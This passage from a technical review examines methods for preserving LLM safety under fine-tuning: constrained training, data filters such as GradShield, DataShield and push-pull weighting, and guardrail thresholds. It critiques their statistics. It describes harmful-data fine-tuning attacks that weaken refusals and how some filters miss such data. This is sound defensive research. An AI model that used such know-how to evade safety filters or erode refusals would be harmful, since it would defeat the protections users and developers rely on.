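So the method also limits an average in practice. Unlike the usual average limit, it doesn't let gains on some examples offset losses on others, and it is strict enough to keep 95% of the examples within the threshold. It still allows rare severe failures, since one example in a thousand could lose 5 nats if no other example got worse.

A correction to the gradient enforces the limit during training. Let v be the direction that ordinary fine-tuning would take, and let g be the average ramp minus ε, so that g is positive when the model breaks the limit. The method uses the direction d closest to v that satisfies

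∇g·d ≤ −κ·g,

where κ is a positive constant. If v already satisfies this, d equals v. Otherwise

d = v − m·∇g, with m = (∇g·v + κ·g)/‖∇g‖².

Suppose ∇g = (1, 0), v = (2, 1) and κ = 1. If the model is at the limit, g is 0 and the corrected direction is (0, 1), which drops the part of the step that would harm safety. If g is −0.5, the model has some room left and the corrected direction is (0.5, 1).

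The multiplier m is a penalty weight that the method recalculates at every step, whereas Safe RLHF adjusts its weight only in response to past costs. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to the inverse of the learning rate. To a first approximation, this lets a single step take the model all the way to the safety limit, and requires a step that starts over the limit to bring the model fully back to it. Individual steps can still break the limit because they estimate g and its gradient from only ten safety examples per step.

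### Results on math and sentiment

Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three open models on 5,000 safe answers to produce what they call the aligned models. They then trained LoRA adapters on 1,000 examples of a task. In the main test, they replaced half of these examples with harmful requests and answers. The harm rate is the share of 700 harmful prompts for which an automatic harm classifier scored the model's response above 0.4 in at least one category. They measured accuracy on 200 test questions per task.

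The table shows results for Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K math problems. Fine-tuned results are means over three random seeds, with the standard deviation between seeds given after the ± sign.

| Method | How it protects safety | Harm rate (%) | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| aligned model | no task fine-tuning | 35.0 | 17.0 |
| AsFT | penalises changes away from the alignment direction | 34.8 ± 0.6 | 13.8 ± 1.6 |
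| SafeLoRA | projects the adapter onto safer directions after training | 35.8 ± 1.2 | 13.5 ± 0.5 |
| chance-constrained | limits the share of degraded examples | 36.0 ± 5.2 | 26.7 ± 11.0 |
| SafeGrad | resolves conflicts between task and safety gradients | 49.5 ± 2.6 | 54.2 ± 8.3 |
| Lisa | alternates between task and safety data | 53.2 ± 3.2 | 29.0 ± 4.1 |
| plain fine-tuning | no protection | 63.7 ± 4.7 | 63.3 ± 6.4 |

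On these means, the chance-constrained method is on the frontier, but it dominates none of the baselines. AsFT and SafeLoRA have slightly lower harm rates but are only about half as accurate. SafeGrad, Lisa, plain fine-tuning and the study's three other baselines (Vaccine, Booster and SaLoRA) are more accurate but more harmful. The chance-constrained method is also the most accurate of the three fine-tuned models whose harm rates are within about a point of the aligned model's.

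It also does better than choosing randomly between existing models for each request. Sending 7% of requests to SafeGrad and the rest to the aligned model would give the same 36% harm rate, but an accuracy of just under 20%.

The method does much better on SST-2, the task of judging whether a film review is positive. The same model had a harm rate of 34.0% and an accuracy of 95.7%, so it dominates AsFT (37.1% and 95.2%), SafeLoRA (36.3% and 95.2%) and Booster (66.5% and 94.3%). The most accurate baseline scored 97.5%, a lead of fewer than four questions out of 200, but its harm rate was 54.0%. The aligned model already scored 94.0% on this task, so there was little gain from fine-tuning for the constraint to remove. On GSM8K, plain fine-tuning raised accuracy by 46 points, and the constraint removed most of that gain.

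The choice of reference model affects how good these results look. For the other two models, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the initial safety training raised the harm rate from 43.4% to 54.6% and from 55.3% to 78.6%, respectively. Keeping harm at the level reached after that training is therefore a modest achievement. The original Qwen-3.5-9B, with a harm rate of 43.4% and an accuracy of 38.0% on GSM8K, dominates the chance-constrained version (54.8% and 32.5%). The same is true of the original model in five of the nine combinations of model and task. A developer should measure retained safety from the model they would otherwise deploy, even if training starts from a different checkpoint.

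Starting from a safer model didn't solve this problem. Entesari and Fazlyab used another method, Antibody, to produce an aligned version of Qwen-3.5-4B with a harm rate of 20.4%. After they applied their own method to it, the harm rate rose to between 34.7% and 37.8% on the three tasks. They suggest that the probability of fixed safe answers doesn't fully capture the extra safety, and that the safer model may need a smaller τ. The answers a model writes therefore need to be tested even when it meets the constraint on safety examples.

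### Accuracy at a fixed harm rate

Entesari and Fazlyab's method maximises task performance within a safety limit, so they argue that it should be judged on accuracy against methods that keep harm at the aligned model's level, not on whether it dominates every baseline. This is the right comparison for a developer who has to meet such a limit.

Judging by the mean results, the paper's claim holds for all three models if "at the aligned level" allows one extra percentage point of harm. For Qwen-3.5-4B, the result depends on that allowance. At a strict harm limit of 35.0%, the chance-constrained method exceeds the limit, and the aligned model is the most accurate choice. For limits from 36.0% up to 49.5%, the chance-constrained method is the most accurate fine-tuned model in the study that meets the limit. From 49.5%, SafeGrad also meets the limit and is twice as accurate.

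The claim is weaker as a comparison of techniques, because the math results show each baseline at only one setting. Entesari and Fazlyab set the weight on SafeGrad's safety term to 1.0. A larger weight might lower its harm rate to 36%, but its accuracy at that weight is unknown. The coin flip guarantees almost 20% accuracy, and SafeGrad would need to beat that by about 7 points to match the new method.

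Entesari and Fazlyab repeated the experiment with fewer harmful examples in the training data. This varies the strength of the attack rather than a setting of the method, so it doesn't trace a frontier. But data with few harmful examples is probably closer to what most users would supply. With 5% harmful examples, the new method had a harm rate of 38.6% and an accuracy of 39.5%, while SafeGrad had 41.5% and 62.3%. To prefer the new method, a developer would have to value a one-point reduction in harm as much as about 8 points of accuracy. With 50% harmful examples, about 2 points was enough.

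### Sampling error and differences between seeds

A different set of test questions would have given slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score s, measured on n independent questions that are each right or wrong, as

√(s·(1 − s)/n).

For the chance-constrained method on GSM8K, the standard error is √(0.36 × 0.64/700), or 1.8 points, for the harm rate and √(0.267 × 0.733/200), or 3.1 points, for accuracy. The 95% intervals are about ±3.6 and ±6.1 points. These figures are for a single trained model.

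The spread between seeds measures how much the result changes when the researchers repeat the training with the same test questions. For the new method, this spread is 5.2 points for harm and 11.0 for accuracy, about three times the sampling error. For SafeLoRA's accuracy, it is 0.5 points, much less than the sampling error of 2.4. A small ± in the table therefore doesn't mean the score is precise. The error from having only 200 questions would remain even with more seeds, and adding questions wouldn't make training more stable.

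The new method's harm rate is 1.2 points higher than AsFT's, but this difference could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 2.6 points if the two errors are independent. Miller recommends comparing models question by question, because their scores on the same questions tend to be correlated. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error to about 1.8 points, which is still larger than the difference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this paired analysis to more than two models, which would suit a table like this one.

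The new method scored 12.9 points higher than AsFT in accuracy. This difference is large compared with sampling error, but accuracy varies enough between seeds to give the difference a standard error of 6.4 points. With only three runs per method, a 95% interval extends more than 25 points in each direction and includes zero.

The mean may also be misleading. In a side experiment, Entesari and Fazlyab report one GSM8K run of their method on the same model, with a harm rate of 30.3% and an accuracy of 14.0%. If this is one of the three seeds behind the mean, the other two averaged about 39% harm and 33% accuracy, which closely fits the reported standard deviations. In that case, the method's average harm rate matches the aligned model's mainly because it includes a run that stayed safe but learned no math. The other two runs learned some math, but their harm rates averaged about 4 points above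 the aligned model's.

Even the calculated errors may be too small. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% below the true value. If that applied here, the 1.8 points for harm would become 3.0 to 4.5. One possible cause is that some questions are related. Miller found that accounting for questions that share a text passage tripled the standard error on one reading test.

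### The search and the missing curves

Entesari and Fazlyab took the baselines' hyperparameters from the original papers where they could. For their own method, they tried nine combinations of τ, ε and β, all on SST-2 with Qwen-3.5-4B, which gave it an apparently small tuning advantage. Harm rates ranged from 30.0% to 35.0%, and accuracy from 92.0% to 93.5%, a difference of three questions. The combination they chose had a harm rate of 32.0% and an accuracy of 92.0%, and six of the other eight dominated it. They reported only one result per combination, so these differences may be noise.

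The search on SST-2 can't show how the method trades accuracy for safety, because almost any setting works on that task. A search on GSM8K would be more informative, but Entesari and Fazlyab reused the SST-2 settings there. The baselines' borrowed weights are just as uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues found that only a narrow range of weights works for math.

Computing the safety gradient roughly doubles the time per training step, from 137 milliseconds for plain fine-tuning to 282. SafeGrad and AsFT were slower, at 335 and 526 milliseconds. Entesari and Fazlyab also tried a version that uses less compute. It adjusts a penalty weight during training, as Safe RLHF does, and avoids the separate gradient calculation. In single runs on GSM8K, its harm rate was 38.0%, compared with 30.3% for the full method, and its accuracy was 15.5%, compared with 14.0%.

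At these speeds, measuring full curves would be practical. A run of 2,000 steps takes about 9 minutes with the new method and 11 with SafeGrad, so testing five settings of each method with three seeds would need about five hours of training on one A100 processor, plus time for testing. These timings come from SST-2, and the longer math answers would take more time. Testing on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, as Zhang and colleagues did, would reduce the sampling error in accuracy from 3.1 points to 1.2. Results would still vary between seeds, so any setting near the developer's harm limit would need more than three runs.

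## Filter thresholds on training data and on outputs

A developer can also preserve safety by filtering text, without changing the training objective. A data filter removes examples from the training set before fine-tuning. An output filter blocks users' requests or the model's answers while the finished model is in use.

Drawing a curve takes much more computation for a data filter than for an output filter. Each new threshold on the data produces a different training set, which requires another fine-tuned model. Ten thresholds for each of 1,000 users would take 10,000 training runs. With an output filter the model stays the same, so a researcher can score every request and answer once and calculate the whole curve from the stored scores.

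The experiments in this section use public datasets instead of individual users' histories. Their charts show task performance, or the share of harmless questions that get an answer, in place of per-user fit.

### Scoring examples by their effect on refusals

Some training examples weaken refusals even though they look harmless, so a filter that only reads the text can miss them. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, score each example by its likely effect on the model. They give the reference model a harmful request and compare two possible first words of its answer: "I", which usually begins a refusal such as "I cannot", and "Sure". The model's safety score is

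S = logit("I") − logit("Sure"),

where a logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Let a be the update direction that the training loss on the example produces, and b the gradient of S. A training step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η·a, so S changes by about −η·(a·b). The harmfulness score of the example is the dot product a·b. If a = (2, 1) and b = (3, −1), the score is 5, and a step with η = 0.01 lowers S by about 0.05. An example with a negative score makes refusal more likely.

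Hu and colleagues prove that, for small learning rates, an average of this product over training approximates how much safer the model would be if the developer left the example out. In practice, they use only the starting weights and a single harmful request. Scores based on one request correlated at 0.92 with the average over nine others.

The threshold comes from a search:

1. Fine-tune the model on all of the user's data and test its safety. If it passes, release it without filtering.
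2. Otherwise, score every example. If two bell curves describe the scores much better than one, put the threshold at the top of the lower group. If not, put it two standard deviations above the mean.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy on the examples below the threshold, then test its safety and usefulness.
4. Lower the threshold if the model is unsafe, or raise it if the model is safe but not useful enough, and repeat.

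If no threshold passes within a set number of attempts, the provider rejects the fine-tuning request.

In the main test, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. Without a filter, the model answered 98% of 100 harmful questions without a refusal phrase. One round of filtering with GradShield reduced this to 1%, and summary quality stayed at 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a milder set of harmful examples, filtering reduced the rate from 16% to 6%. SafeInstr, which adds 100 safe examples to the data instead of removing any, reached 0% with a summary quality of 0.52. Hu and colleagues claim in the abstract that GradShield outperforms all baselines, but on this dataset neither method dominates the other.

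Hu and colleagues also varied the share of harmful examples in a dataset of 1,000. The table shows the percentage of harmful questions the model answered.

| Harmful share of the data | No filter | First threshold | Second threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 95 | 1 | not needed |
| 30% | 98 | 2 | not needed |
| 50% | 98 | 26 | 1 |
| 70% | 99 | 45 | 0 |
| 90% | 97 | 95 | 25 |

The last three rows contain the study's only results for more than one threshold on the same data. At a harmful share of 50%, the stricter threshold lowered summary quality from 0.54 to 0.52. The two points would form a frontier, but such a small difference on 100 test summaries may be noise. The search stops once it finds an acceptable model, so it leaves most of the curve unmeasured.

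The scores are only useful if the model that produces them is still safe. When Hu and colleagues scored data with a model already trained on harmful examples, the filter let through data that made the final model harmful too. A provider that updates a user's model every month should therefore score new data with the original reference model rather than last month's version.

### Removing a fixed share of the data

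Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *DataShield* that a model fine-tuned on data with few or no openly harmful examples can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but becomes more inclined to comply with any request.

Their filter measures how far each example pushes the model towards compliance. They took 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and recorded the model's internal activations for both. The average difference between the two gives a direction v, which they compute at the layer where harmful answers and refusals are easiest to separate. The score of a training example is

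(h(training answer) − h(model's own answer))·v,

where h is the average activation over an answer. Generating the model's own answer to every prompt would be slow, so they approximate its activation with that of the prompt's last token. They then rank the examples, remove the 20% with the highest scores and train on the rest.

The test used 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers. The table shows the percentage of answers to DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests, that were harmful.

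| Model | Before fine-tuning | All 10,000 examples | After removing 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.75 | 23.75 | 14.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.00 | 61.75 | 32.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.50 | 61.75 | 26.75 |

The same data did much less damage to Llama-3 than to the other two models. Removing 20% of it undid 86% of the increase in harm for Llama-3, compared with 58% for Llama-3.1 and 67% for Qwen2.5. Llama-3 still gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests after training on a filtered version of Dolly, another public dataset. Removing a given share of the data can therefore be enough for one combination of model and dataset but far too little for another.

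The choice of examples mattered more than the number removed. When GradSafe, an older ranking method, selected the 20% to remove, Llama-3.1's harm rate on Alpaca fell only from 61.75% to 58.25%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report only safety, so their results don't show how much usefulness the models lost.

*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* measures both. In this January 2026 paper, the filter gives every training example a weight and judges the weighted dataset P as a whole. It uses the optimal transport distance (OT), the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another, where each point is the model's internal representation of an example. The weights minimise

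(1 − λ)·OT(P, Q) − λ·OT(P, M),

where Q is a set of 50 trusted examples from the same task and M is a set of 5,000 harmful ones. The first term pulls the dataset towards the trusted examples, and the second pushes it away from the harmful ones. The main experiments set λ to 0.5 and used 5,000 training examples, of which 10% were harmful. The filter kept the 80% with the highest weights, and those weights also determined how much each remaining example counted in training.

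One chart in the paper plots recall, the share of harmful examples that the filter removes, against the share of all data removed. A researcher who knows which examples are harmful can draw this chart from a single ranking, without training any models. Random removal would give a straight line, with 20% of the harmful examples gone when 20% of the data is gone. The push-pull method reached almost 100% recall after removing very little data. The pull-only version had high recall by the time about 20% of the data was removed, while the push-only version's recall rose slowly in a roughly straight line. Recall for SEAL, a method that trains a separate ranking model, stayed nearly flat.

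A filter with high recall can still remove useful data. If 500 of 5,000 examples are harmful, a filter that removes 1,000 must remove at least 500 harmless ones. Recall also doesn't measure the safety of the trained model, because the examples left in the data can still weaken refusals.

The paper includes a sweep with new training runs that varies the share of data kept from 10% to 90%. But for each run it reports only the average of a helpfulness score and a safety score, which stayed near 0.8. The average would stay there whether neither score changed or safety rose as much as helpfulness fell, so the sweep doesn't show a frontier.

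The main results list the two scores separately. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning on four datasets.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B, unfiltered | Llama-3.1-8B, filtered | Qwen3-8B, unfiltered | Qwen3-8B, filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SlimOrca | 42.6 | 19.7 | 64.9 | 16.6 |
| AGNews | 29.1 | 5.4 | 62.6 | 23.9 |
| MetaMathQA | 37.1 | 3.3 | 67.0 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | 40.3 | 7.4 | 66.5 | 23.1 |

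Filtering made both models safer on every dataset, but its effect on helpfulness differed between them. On MetaMathQA, Llama's helpfulness rose from 3.46 to 3.60 out of 5, so the filtered model dominates the unfiltered one. Qwen's fell from 3.61 to 3.47, so neither version of Qwen dominates the other. The same happened on SlimOrca. Filtering that doesn't reduce one model's helpfulness may therefore still reduce another's.

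### A bound on the loss of useful data

Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes a formula for the useful data that remains after filtering. The paper is a position paper without experiments, and it concerns the much larger datasets that developers use to train a model in the first place. Let s be the share of harmful documents that the filter removes, and let r be the number of dual-use documents, which are both harmful and useful, divided by the number of useful ones. The bound is

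share of useful documents kept ≥ 1 − s·r.

If r is 0.05 and the filter removes 90% of the harmful documents, at least 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 95.5% of the useful documents remain. For someone like the vaccine researcher in Tan and colleagues' example, r might be as high as 0.5, and the guaranteed minimum would fall to 55%.

Young states the bound for any filtered dataset, but it also requires that the filter remove no harmless useful documents and that it not remove dual-use documents at a higher rate than harmful documents in general. Suppose a dataset has 100 harmful documents and 200 useful ones, with 10 counted in both groups, so r is again 0.05. If a filter removes just those 10, it has removed 10% of the harmful documents, and the bound implies that 99.5% of the useful ones remain. Only 190 of the 200, or 95%, actually do.

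Violations of the first condition can cause larger losses. If all 4,500 harmless examples in the push-pull experiments are useful and none of the harmful ones are, then r is zero and the bound implies no loss. But a filter that keeps 4,000 examples can retain at most 89% of the useful ones. A complete estimate has to subtract the harmless examples that the filter removes by mistake. It would still count documents rather than measure the trained model's performance.

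### A threshold sweep from stored scores

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) shows how a single set of scores can produce a whole curve. Jev is a commercial model that answers a developer's question with a probability, in this case the probability that a text is harmful. The researchers used it to guard Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on 970 prompts. AdvBench supplied 520 harmful prompts, and XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal, supplied another 200 harmful ones and 250 harmless ones that contain alarming words. The researchers stored the language model's answer and Jev's scores for each prompt, then calculated what would have happened at each threshold.

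The simplest design is a single gate that blocks a prompt if its score reaches the threshold. A tiered design blocks prompts with high scores and admits those with low scores. For prompts in between, the model writes an answer and Jev checks it before the user sees it. In the table, the tiered settings are the lower and upper thresholds for prompts, followed by the threshold for answers.

| System | All harmful prompts answered (%) | XSTest harmful prompts answered (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
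| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no filter | 73.2 | 89.0 | 1.2 |
| single gate, 0.50 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 10.8 |
| single gate, 0.765 | 4.6 | 14.5 | 4.0 |
| tiered, 0.30/0.90/0.50 | 5.6 | 18.5 | 4.0 |
| tiered, 0.60/0.80/0.45 | 3.9 | 12.5 | 4.0 |

In the original comparison, neither the single gate at 0.50 nor the tiered filter at 0.30/0.90/0.50 dominates. Raising the gate's threshold to 0.765 gives the same refusal rate as the original tiered filter with fewer harmful answers, so the gate dominates. Retuning all three of the tiered filter's thresholds reverses that order.

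The threshold affects the two sets of harmful prompts differently. Jev gave AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.98, so almost any threshold blocks them. XSTest's harmful prompts averaged 0.87. Raising the single gate from 0.50 to 0.765 increased the number of prompts answered from two to about four out of 520 for AdvBench, and from 15 to 29 out of 200 for XSTest's harmful prompts. A researcher who tested only on AdvBench would conclude that the threshold hardly affects safety. Pooling the two sets also partly hides the difference, because AdvBench makes up 72% of the harmful prompts.

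The best threshold for classifying prompts also differed from the best one for the complete system. Jev classified prompts best at 0.60, while the system with a single gate scored best at 0.74. One reason could be that the language model itself refuses some harmful prompts. In an invented example, a higher threshold admits ten more harmful prompts and eight more harmless ones, so the classifier makes two more mistakes. If the language model refuses three of those harmful prompts and answers all the harmless ones, the system gives seven more harmful answers but eight fewer wrong refusals, so it makes one fewer mistake overall.

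The two thresholds in the study don't isolate this effect, because Cognetti and Krishnamachari used different measures to choose them. Both measures are based on F1, which combines the share of blocked prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the filter blocks. They chose the classification threshold using the F1 for harmful prompts alone, and the system threshold using the average of that score and the equivalent score for harmless prompts. The average gives more weight to wrong refusals and so favours a higher threshold. Both measures also depend on the mix of prompts, and 74% of the study's prompts were harmful, a far larger share than a provider would normally see.

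The safety measure counts answers whether or not they are harmful. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found that six were safe. Six of the 13 answers that the original tiered filter blocked were also safe.

### Choosing a threshold on held-out prompts

If a researcher chooses a threshold and reports its score on the same safety test, the score will usually be too good, because the threshold partly fits accidents of those particular prompts. Gupta and colleagues used fresh data to guard against the same error. The reported figure is even less informative when the threshold is chosen to meet a limit. The single gate's refusal rate in the table is 4.0% because Cognetti and Krishnamachari adjusted the threshold until the rate met a 4% limit.

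In a further test, Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose the threshold on 60% of the prompts and reported the result on the other 40%. They allowed at most 10% of harmless prompts to be refused in the first set, but 14% were refused in the second. The second set had only 100 harmless prompts, so a refusal rate of 14% or more would occur about 12% of the time even if the true rate were 10%.

The tiered filter's advantage also disappeared. Both designs answered 2.8% of the held-out harmful prompts and refused 14% of the harmless ones. The selected tiered filter had equal lower and upper thresholds, so it never checked an answer and worked as a single gate. In the search on the full dataset, the tiered design had about half a million possible threshold combinations, which gave it many more chances than the single gate to fit chance features of the prompts.

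A data filter needs the same separation, with one set of harmful prompts for deciding when to stop the search and another for the final score. Hu and colleagues don't describe separate sets. Most of their results use the first threshold, which depends only on the training data, so any reuse of prompts would mainly affect longer searches. Picking the best of many noisy training runs raises a related problem.

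A developer can allow for some of the uncertainty when choosing the threshold. Suppose n harmless prompts and one future prompt come from the same source in random order, and no two scores are equal. If the threshold blocks k of the n, the chance that it blocks the future prompt is at most (k + 1)/(n + 1). With 150 prompts and a 10% limit on that chance, the threshold can block at most 14, which gives a bound of 15/151, or 9.9%. Blocking 15 would raise the bound to 16/151, or 10.6%.

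*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to several limits. Its system checks a series of scores in a fixed order, and the first score above its threshold determines the action. For example, the system might refuse if an answer seems unsafe, and otherwise generate a new one if the answer is too similar to earlier ones. Each action has a penalty, and the provider limits its average. The algorithm sets the first threshold as low as it can while keeping the average penalty for refusals within its limit, then sets the second threshold given the first, which avoids searching through all combinations.

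Joshi and colleagues prove that the average cost of each action on new requests stays within its limit. Under further conditions, the gap between the average cost and the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets (the prompts used to choose the thresholds), so an unlucky set can still push the average cost above its limit.

They tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, aiming to maximise helpfulness under two safety limits and one limit on uncertainty. Varying the limits gave smooth frontiers between helpfulness and safety. Over a wide range of limits, their method did better on helpfulness than Learn then Test, a general method that corrects for testing many settings and can be overly cautious as a result. With three limits, the frontier is a surface rather than a curve, so a chart of helpfulness against one safety limit is a fair comparison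 only if the other two limits are the same for both methods.

### Filters for individual users

None of these studies filtered real users' histories, so the effects on personalization can only be inferred. A shared threshold would probably remove very different shares of different users' data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that, in the Dolly dataset, brainstorming and open questions made up much more of the high-risk examples than of the low-risk ones, which were mostly classification and information extraction. One high-risk example was a reflective answer about being a parent. A threshold that removes 20% of all data might remove 5% from someone who mostly sorts documents and 35% from someone who talks about their life. The second person would lose more of the data that a personal model needs.

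Removing the same share of every user's training data filters some users too little and others too much. If half of a user's 1,000 examples are harmful, removing 200 leaves at least 300 harmful ones, while a user with clean data loses 200 examples with no safety benefit. GradShield's search adapts to each dataset and removes nothing if the model trained on the unfiltered data passes the safety test. It would need at least one training run and one safety test per user, which the provider may already be running.

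The push-pull method instead needs 50 trusted examples from the same task. When the researchers replaced them with safe examples from a general dataset, 54.3% of the answers on SlimOrca were harmful, compared with 42.6% without any filter. If other people's safe examples are a similarly poor substitute for a user's own, someone would have to check 50 examples from each user's history.

Small datasets would make the results noisy. Suppose a filter catches each harmful example with 90% probability. A user with 500 harmful examples will keep about 50 of them, while a user with two has a 19% chance of keeping at least one. Hu and colleagues found that training on a single harmful example can lower the model's safety score considerably, so two similar users could end up with models that differ in safety.

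Training itself adds more variation. When a filter based on Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful text, was applied to Hu and colleagues' set of implicitly harmful examples, the attack success rate averaged 53%, with a standard deviation of 25 points over five random seeds. Results from large datasets also may not predict those from small ones. In DataShield's experiments with unfiltered Alpaca data, going from 1,000 random examples to 10,000 lowered Llama-3's harm rate on DirectHarm4 from 36.75% to 23.75% but raised Llama-3.1's from 26.25% to 61.75%.

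Output filters avoid the noise from training, but setting a personal threshold still requires data. By the formula above, a developer who wants to guarantee a refusal rate of at most 4% for one user needs at least 24 of that user's harmless requests, even if the filter blocks none of them. Pooling requests from many users provides enough data, but then the guarantee covers only the average refusal rate. If the filter refuses 5% of harmless requests from nine users and 55% from a tenth, and all ten send equally many, the average is 10%.

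Some errors would remain at any threshold. Jev gave a score of 0.88 both to a question about how best to choke an opponent in judo, which XSTest labels safe, and to a question about ways of executing a person, which XSTest labels unsafe. A threshold high enough to admit the first question for a judo coach would also admit the second. To admit only the first, the filter would need a score that takes the user or the context into account.

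## Tuning effort and compute in method comparisons

Cognetti and Krishnamachari's tiered filter had about half a million possible threshold combinations, and its advantage disappeared on new prompts. Comparisons of training methods have a similar problem. Each trial requires a training run, so researchers often tune their own method and copy the baselines' settings from older papers. The clearest evidence of how much this matters concerns LoRA adapters.

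### Learning rates and variants of LoRA

A LoRA adapter adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices, B and A, to each weight matrix. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, sets the size of the adapter. In standard, or vanilla, LoRA, B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the reference model.

Researchers have published dozens of LoRA variants, some with large reported gains. PiSSA initializes A and B from the largest components of the original weight matrix, and the PiSSA paper reports an improvement of around 10% on GSM8K with Llama models. DoRA learns changes in the size and direction of the weights separately, and the DoRA paper reports gains of 37.2% on commonsense questions.

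*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) checked how 64 papers of this kind tuned vanilla LoRA. Of these, 46 tried fewer than three values for its learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Only one paper varied the learning rate, the batch size and the rank.

Lee and colleagues then tested vanilla LoRA and nine variants on four models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. They searched learning rates on a grid in which each value was about 1.8 times the previous one, over a range wide enough to include each method's best value. For some combinations of model and task, they also varied the batch size and rank. The table gives the gap between the best and worst methods at rank 128, each at its best setting.

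| Model and task | Methods compared | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B, math | 10 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction following | 2 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-3-1B, math | 5 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, math | 5 | 0.43 |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 5 | 1.75 |
| Llama-2-13B, math | 5 | 1.81 |

PiSSA's lead of around 10% shrank to less than half a point on Llama-2-7B in the re-evaluation, although the math score there includes a second test besides GSM8K. DoRA's original gain is harder to compare because the re-evaluation's only commonsense test used Gemma-3-1B. All ten methods peaked at about 37% on that test.

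A single learning rate can make either of two equally good methods look better. These are the accuracies of vanilla LoRA and PiSSA on math with Gemma-3-1B and a batch size of 64:

| Learning rate | Vanilla LoRA (%) | PiSSA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.000063 | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.002 | 13.3 | 9.6 |

At a learning rate of 0.000063, PiSSA leads vanilla LoRA by 4.9 points, but at 0.002 vanilla LoRA leads by 3.8. Their best scores differ by 0.2 points, well within the variation between training runs.

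Lee and colleagues explain the different optimal rates by the curvature of the loss. For a single weight θ with loss h·θ²/2, the gradient is h·θ, and a step with learning rate η gives

θ_new = (1 − η·h)·θ.

The weight reaches the minimum in one step if the learning rate η is 1/h, where h is the curvature of the loss, and moves further away at every step if η is above 2/h. A loss with ten times the curvature therefore needs a tenth of the learning rate. A network's loss has different curvatures in different directions, and the highest curvature limits the learning rate.

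On Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA's starting point had about ten times the curvature of vanilla LoRA's, and its best learning rate was ten times lower. This inverse relation is only approximate for other variants. LoRA-GA, which derives its starting values from the task's gradient, had up to 100 times the curvature but a best learning rate only 18 times lower. The measurements cover only the start of training, so they can't explain the best learning rates of variants that start where vanilla LoRA does but update differently.

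He, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result a month earlier in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, which covered 20 variants and 22 tasks, including image classification, in over 3,000 experiments. The learning rate mattered more than the other hyperparameters, and a well-tuned vanilla LoRA matched or beat most of the variants.

Lee and colleagues point to LoRA-One as an exception, since its developers swept learning rates and still found a lead of about 2% on Llama. Small differences also appeared at particular ranks. On math with Gemma-3-1B, DoRA led vanilla LoRA by 1.1 points at rank 8, while PiSSA trailed by up to 1.7 points at ranks of 32 or less and led slightly at 128 and above. A provider with millions of users would want small adapters, so a comparison at rank 128 could lead it to choose the wrong variant.

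Neither study measured safety. Lee and colleagues note that some variants may forget less of what the model knew before, so two variants could reach the same accuracy while one keeps more of the model's refusals. That variant would dominate the other on a chart of user fit against retained safety.

### Learning rates and retained safety

A test of a safety method at several learning rates appears in Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), *Learning to Stay Safe*. Their training objective is

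(1 − β)·L_task + β·KL, with β = 0.1 + 0.8·s,

where the KL term penalises distance from the reference model and s is a risk score between 0 and 1 for the current training examples. The score comes from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations or from a second language model that judges its answers. Training on harmless examples can therefore change the model freely, while harmful ones pull it back towards the reference.

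The main alternative is constrained SFT, which penalises changes to the first few words of an answer most heavily because refusals usually begin there. Goel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 300 harmful examples with each method, at four learning rates from 0.0000002 to 0.0002. The attack success rate stayed low at every learning rate with the adaptive method, but rose sharply at the higher ones with constrained SFT.

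This suggests that the learning rate affects comparisons of safety as well as accuracy, but it doesn't show which method has the better frontier. All the training data was harmful, so a model that learned nothing would have scored best. A low learning rate might make constrained SFT just as safe, but it could also keep the model from learning enough from a useful dataset. Checking this would require a learning-rate sweep that also measures performance on a useful task.

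The original comparison also used LoRA for the adaptive method but full fine-tuning for constrained SFT. Goel and colleagues corrected this mismatch by running all four combinations of method and training type. The table gives attack success rates in percent after training on the harmful examples.

| Model | Constrained, LoRA | Adaptive, LoRA | Constrained, full | Adaptive, full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
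| Phi-3.5-mini | 5.67 | 1.67 | 5.33 | 2.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67 | 3.67 | 4.33 | 3.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.33 | 5.69 | 13.67 | 6.67 |
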